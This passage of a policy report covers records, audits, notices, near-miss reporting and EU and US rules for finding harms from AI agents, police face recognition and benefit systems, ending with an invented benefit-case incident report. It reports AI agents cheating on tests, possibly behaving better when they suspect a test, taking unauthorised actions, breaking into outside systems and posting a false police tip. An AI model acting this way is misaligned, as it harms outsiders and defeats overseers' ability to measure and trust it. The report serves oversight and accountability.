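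Testers can reduce this risk by using simulated websites, accounts and customers, as most of the tests described here do. After the incident, AISI said it would restrict agents' internet access, watch runs as they happen and check that agents can solve each task by legitimate means. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that by October AISI had described several layers of protection and acknowledged that no single layer was enough. Restricting internet access has a drawback, because AISI had allowed it partly so that agents could download the tools they needed. But AISI discovered the behaviour only when a general security alert went off, and relying on such alerts is a poor way to find out that a test has reached real people.

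Simulations have a different problem, because the model may recognise that it is in one. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured rate of harm will be too low. The rate could also be too high, if the model believes the people in the test are fictional and so does something it would not do to a real person. AISI could not establish whether or when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes the same uncertainty about the models in Anthropic's incidents.

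A clean test result can therefore be ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR says it might worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Repeating the same test would not resolve this ambiguity. The tester would need to compare the results with the agent's behaviour in real work, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

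## What records, investigations and reports should be required once a system is in use?

To check whether an agent behaves the same way in real work as in tests, a tester needs records of that work, which the operator usually holds. Police forces, benefit agencies and armies also hold most of the evidence about their own errors. Seven practices would each capture some of the harms that now go uncounted, but the law requires only some of these practices, mostly from a few companies.

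### Logs that the operator cannot rewrite

An action log shows what a system did, when, on what evidence and with whose approval. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends detailed logs. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to a lawyers' summary, National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, logs should be time-stamped, tamper-resistant and out of the agent's reach. This protects the log from the agent, but a company could still delete an embarrassing entry.

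An operator can make changes to its log detectable without handing the log over. Each day it computes a cryptographic hash of the log, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint, and sends it to an outside body. If anyone later changes even one character of the log, it will no longer match the hash. The outside body learns nothing about the log's contents until an investigator needs them.

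A fingerprint can't reveal an action the operator never logged. To find one, an investigator needs a separate record from the system the agent acted on, such as the Philadelphia police website that had held Claude's false tip since July. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends relying on such records and treating an agent's account of itself as a claim.

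Digital fingerprints of logs cost almost nothing, but storing the logs themselves for a long time is expensive and intrusive. Logs can contain faces, medical details and private messages, so privacy advocates have good reason to want early deletion. One compromise is to keep the full record of every flagged decision until the deadline for appeals and complaints has passed, and to delete images of passers-by who triggered no alert.

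### Audits of decisions that nobody contested

Random audits catch wrong decisions that nobody appealed, and they take fairly little staff time. If each check takes five hours, 300 checks take 1,500 hours, or most of a year's work for one investigator. Michigan, by comparison, had to re-examine more than 60,000 fraud findings.

Officials may resist an audit because it can reopen cases they consider closed. The Dutch minister objected to new assessments for the same reason. If the agency promises not to reclaim money from anyone in the sample, it will have to let some people keep overpayments.

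Auditors also need a third category, "unresolved", for cases where the evidence is missing or contradictory. Without it, those cases are decided by presumption, as they were for the unidentified men killed in drone strikes. The category turns a single error rate into a range, which is harder to advertise or defend in parliament. Reviewers could also use it to avoid awkward findings, so they should say what evidence is missing and set a date for looking again. The agency should publish how many cases remain unresolved and how long they have been so.

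### Notice to the people affected

Police should record a facial recognition match in the case file and tell the suspect about it so that he can challenge it, even if a witness later picked out the same face. Departments that regard a match as only a lead will object. Notice before an arrest could help a guilty person escape, but notice at the time of arrest would avoid that problem.

Michigan sent questions to online accounts that claimants allegedly never checked, so an operator should record both when it sent a notice and whether the person received it.

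Organisations also need to be told when an agent compromises their systems. The TechRadar piece counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, about half of which reached an outside party. It reports that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The piece also criticises the American practices for neglecting victims. This is partly unfair, because the practices do ask companies to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target. But they are mainly for organisations that train and test agents, and they give a hospital or a website owner little help in detecting an agent.

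Contracts can also delay a warning when several companies supply parts of the same system. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop asked for stronger contract terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

### Near misses and exposure

Near misses are much more common than serious harms, so they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

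Eurasia Review proposes that a near-miss report include the agent's assignment and tools, the action that went beyond the assignment, the evidence, how the action was detected and contained, any effect on outsiders, and the conditions for restarting. It also recommends that investigators separate what the agent did from their theories about its intentions.

The main burden is the staff time needed to read the reports, most of which will be minor. Small developers may be unable to afford the logs and experts that large laboratories have, so Eurasia Review suggests common templates and shared testing facilities. A regulator should not treat a high number of near misses as proof of bad conduct, because the easiest way for a company to lower its number would then be to stop looking for them.

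Operators should publish every count of errors or harms alongside exposure, meaning how much the system was used: decisions for a benefit agency, faces scanned and alerts for a police force, tasks and irreversible actions for an AI agent. They usually have these numbers already, if only for billing. Companies may object that competitors could use the figures to learn how much business they do. Rounding exposure to two significant digits and publishing it three months late would hide some of that and change the resulting rate by at most about 5%.

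### Investigators with their own powers

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes but does not regulate airlines. Wei and Heim say that this separation, along with the board's insulation from politics, has made companies more willing to cooperate. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a company has less reason to fight the board's conclusion about the cause.

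AI has no public investigator who can demand logs, interview staff and decide what to investigate. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face breach could investigate only what their agreement with OpenAI allowed. A public investigator would need experts, who are scarce, and companies would worry about exposing their trade secrets and security flaws.

Lawyers will probably object too. National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve the legal protections that keep documents out of court. This is sensible for a company that expects to be sued, but it can keep the findings from victims. Companies should have to hand over a factual report of the dates, actions and number of people affected, even if their lawyers' advice stays private.

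Investigators also have to preserve evidence quickly, because an AI system may respond differently to the same input and rerunning it may not reproduce the incident. Under the American practices, developers should preserve the model and the environment it ran in as far as an investigation needs them. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check the analysis. The Hugging Face investigators had to rely heavily on a model that had taken part in the break-in.

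### Europe: duties on paper and duties in force

The EU AI Act requires many of the items on this list for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, employment and public benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. For remote face recognition, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the images that produced a match and the people who verified it. The log doesn't have to include images that produced no match, which protects passers-by but means that missed identifications can't be counted from it.

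Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For many of these systems, they must also tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them, though special rules apply to law enforcement. Police who use such a system to search recorded footage for a face must document each use in the case file. In the United States, police have often failed to document such searches.

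None of these duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules days before they were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A bank's credit software installed in 2026 could therefore remain exempt unless the bank makes such a change. Mondaq finds it unclear whether the amendment also delays the dates for public authorities.

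It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73, which require developers to monitor their systems and report serious incidents, start to apply. The amendment postponed the Act's third chapter, but these articles are in the ninth. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists both duties as in force "with grace period". But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines those systems is in the postponed chapter, so most developers probably won't have to file serious-incident reports before December 2027.

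Article 55 does apply, and it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS. Companies may still be unsure what they must report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a consultancy article, describes a report that the Act may not have required. The amendment also put the AI Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

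The Commission said it had postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were not ready. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also mentions reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied for easier rules. The official reason has some support. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, also found that best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI were still at an early stage. But a police force can record a facial recognition match in an arrest report without a new technical standard.

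The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered some of the worst benefit scandals, such as Australia's Robodebt, which relied on income averaging.

### The American states and the October practices

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets similar duties for the largest developers. The main reporting rules compare as follows:

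| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | What the public sees | Who can demand records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Developer of a high-risk system to national authorities | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No routine publication | National authorities |
| EU, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk to the AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | No routine publication | The Commission |
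| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymised yearly summary | Attorney General, through a lawsuit |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer to a state office | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | Yearly report by the office | Attorney General, through a lawsuit |
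| US practices of October 2026 | Developer or tester to NIST and the NSA | Control incident or near miss | None that is binding | What the company chooses to share | Nobody |

The state laws are written for catastrophes. In California, a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, or harm from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A wrongful arrest, a deleted customer database and the false tip in Philadelphia would not count. California also lets members of the public report incidents, which could reveal some that a developer missed or preferred not to report.

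Illinois has an audit law. An auditor can check whether a company keeps proper records and follows its own procedures, which makes later reports more trustworthy, but such an audit does not count the people a system has harmed.

The October practices define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. Both definitions can apply even if no outsider is harmed, so they would cover many events that the state laws omit.

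"Uninstructed" excludes actions directed by an attacker. If an agent deletes a database on its own initiative, the deletion is a control incident, but it does not count if a hidden instruction on a web page caused it, even though the data loss is the same. An agent that stops the wrong person's pension while doing the job it was given would not count either. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on harm from misuse and malfunction.

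Reporting control incidents to the government is voluntary. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should inform the public "as early as feasible", where appropriate. A federal rule that would require critical-infrastructure companies to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours was still awaiting White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule would not cover a mistaken arrest or benefit decision, because it applies only to cyber incidents.

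### Compulsory reports and candid ones

Wei and Heim examined reporting systems in nine American industries and identified seven choices that their designers have to make. They regard aviation's confidential scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, as the gold standard for voluntary reports:

| Choice | Main options | Aviation's confidential scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
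| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims; a regulator or another body | Aviation staff, to the space agency NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the danger had gone | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Compulsory or voluntary | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential; NASA removes identifying details |
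| What follows | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or penalties | Sharing of safety lessons |

Choices about records, investigations and reports depend on each other. For example, a pilot is more likely to admit misreading an instruction if her report goes to NASA, which cannot fine her. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use these reports to punish people. NASA's reporting scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975.

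Compulsory reporting works better for accountability. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by about 10%. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole.

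The threat of punishment can discourage people from reporting incidents, or even from keeping records. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. A regulator that wants both punishment and candour will therefore probably need two systems. Reporting serious harm should be compulsory, with penalties for concealment. Near misses should be reported confidentially to a body that can't punish the reporter, but filing a confidential report should not exempt a company from a compulsory one.

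Copying aviation may not work. American railways set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim expect AI companies to hesitate because they compete fiercely, and the industry has almost no trade unions like those that help run some aviation schemes. But a handful of companies develop most of the leading models, so even a few members could cover much of the field. A confidential channel could also accept reports from individual engineers, such as those at OpenAI who noticed agents' messages to each other weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

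### Military systems

The EU Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not require a report on a military strike, and neither would the October practices. For American strikes, the main rules are the Pentagon's own. Under a 2022 action plan and a 2023 standing instruction, military commands were to accept reports of civilian harm from outside sources, assess whether American forces had probably caused the harm, and record the result.

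These rules need staff to carry them out. In 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the offices at the centre of the programme, and Central Command lost most of its civilian-harm team. Suppose ten assessors complete 200 assessments a year and confirm civilian harm in 50 of them. One assessor working at the same pace would complete 20 and confirm five, so the official count would fall by 90% even if the strikes killed just as many civilians. A command should therefore publish the number of reports it has not yet assessed, separately from the number it has rejected.

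A targeting record should preserve the software's version, its output and threshold, the evidence the reviewer saw and how long the review took. After the strike, the command should classify the dead as fighters, civilians or unknown. Commanders can reasonably object that publishing these details would show an enemy how to avoid detection. An inspector with a security clearance, working outside the chain of command, could examine the records in secret and publish only the totals and the main failures.

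### An incident report for an invented case

Suppose a city council uses an AI agent to check housing benefit claims, and a caseworker approves each decision to stop a payment. The agent confuses a claimant with another woman who has the same name and date of birth, as well as a well-paid job. A random audit discovers the error, and an independent ombudsman completes this report:

| Field | Entry | What could otherwise go missing |
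|---|---|---|
| Dates | Payment stopped 9 February; error found 12 April; claimant told 13 April; report published 30 April | Which part of the delay came before anyone noticed |
| People affected | One claimant and two children; rent arrears and an eviction notice, later withdrawn | The children, and harm other than the lost money |
| Identification | Name and date of birth matched; tax number missing; score 93, threshold 90 | The weakness of the evidence |
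| Human approval | Caseworker approved 40 stops in ten minutes | The difference between a signature and a check |
| Reference standard | Employer's records and an interview, without the agent's score | Errors repeated by the checker |
| Causes that contributed | Missing tax number (correcting it would very probably have prevented the error); hurried approval (possibly) | Every cause except the one that is easiest to blame |
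| Same fault elsewhere | Nine other stops: five wrong, three right, one unresolved | Victims who did not complain |
| Near misses | Caseworkers rejected 14 other stops based on the same kind of match | Evidence that the fault was common |
| Exposure | 24,000 claims checked and 600 payments stopped, January to March | The denominator |
| Appeals and random audit | 45 appeals, 20 successful; of 100 uncontested stops audited, 12 wrong, 81 right, 7 unresolved | Errors among the other 555 stops; the estimate for all 600 is 14% to 21%, before sampling error |
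| Notice | Letter returned unopened; claimant reached by telephone | The fact that she could not have appealed |
| Records | Log matches the fingerprint held by the state archive; two days of entries missing | Later changes, and gaps |
| Investigator | Ombudsman; full access to logs; former caseworker declined an interview | Limits on what the investigation could establish |
| Responsibility | Council accepts liability; contract dispute with the supplier continues | The difference between causing a harm and owing compensation |

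The public version would leave out anything that could identify the family. If the ombudsman could not complete a field, they would enter "unknown" and give the reason, because a blank could mean either that nothing happened or that nobody checked.
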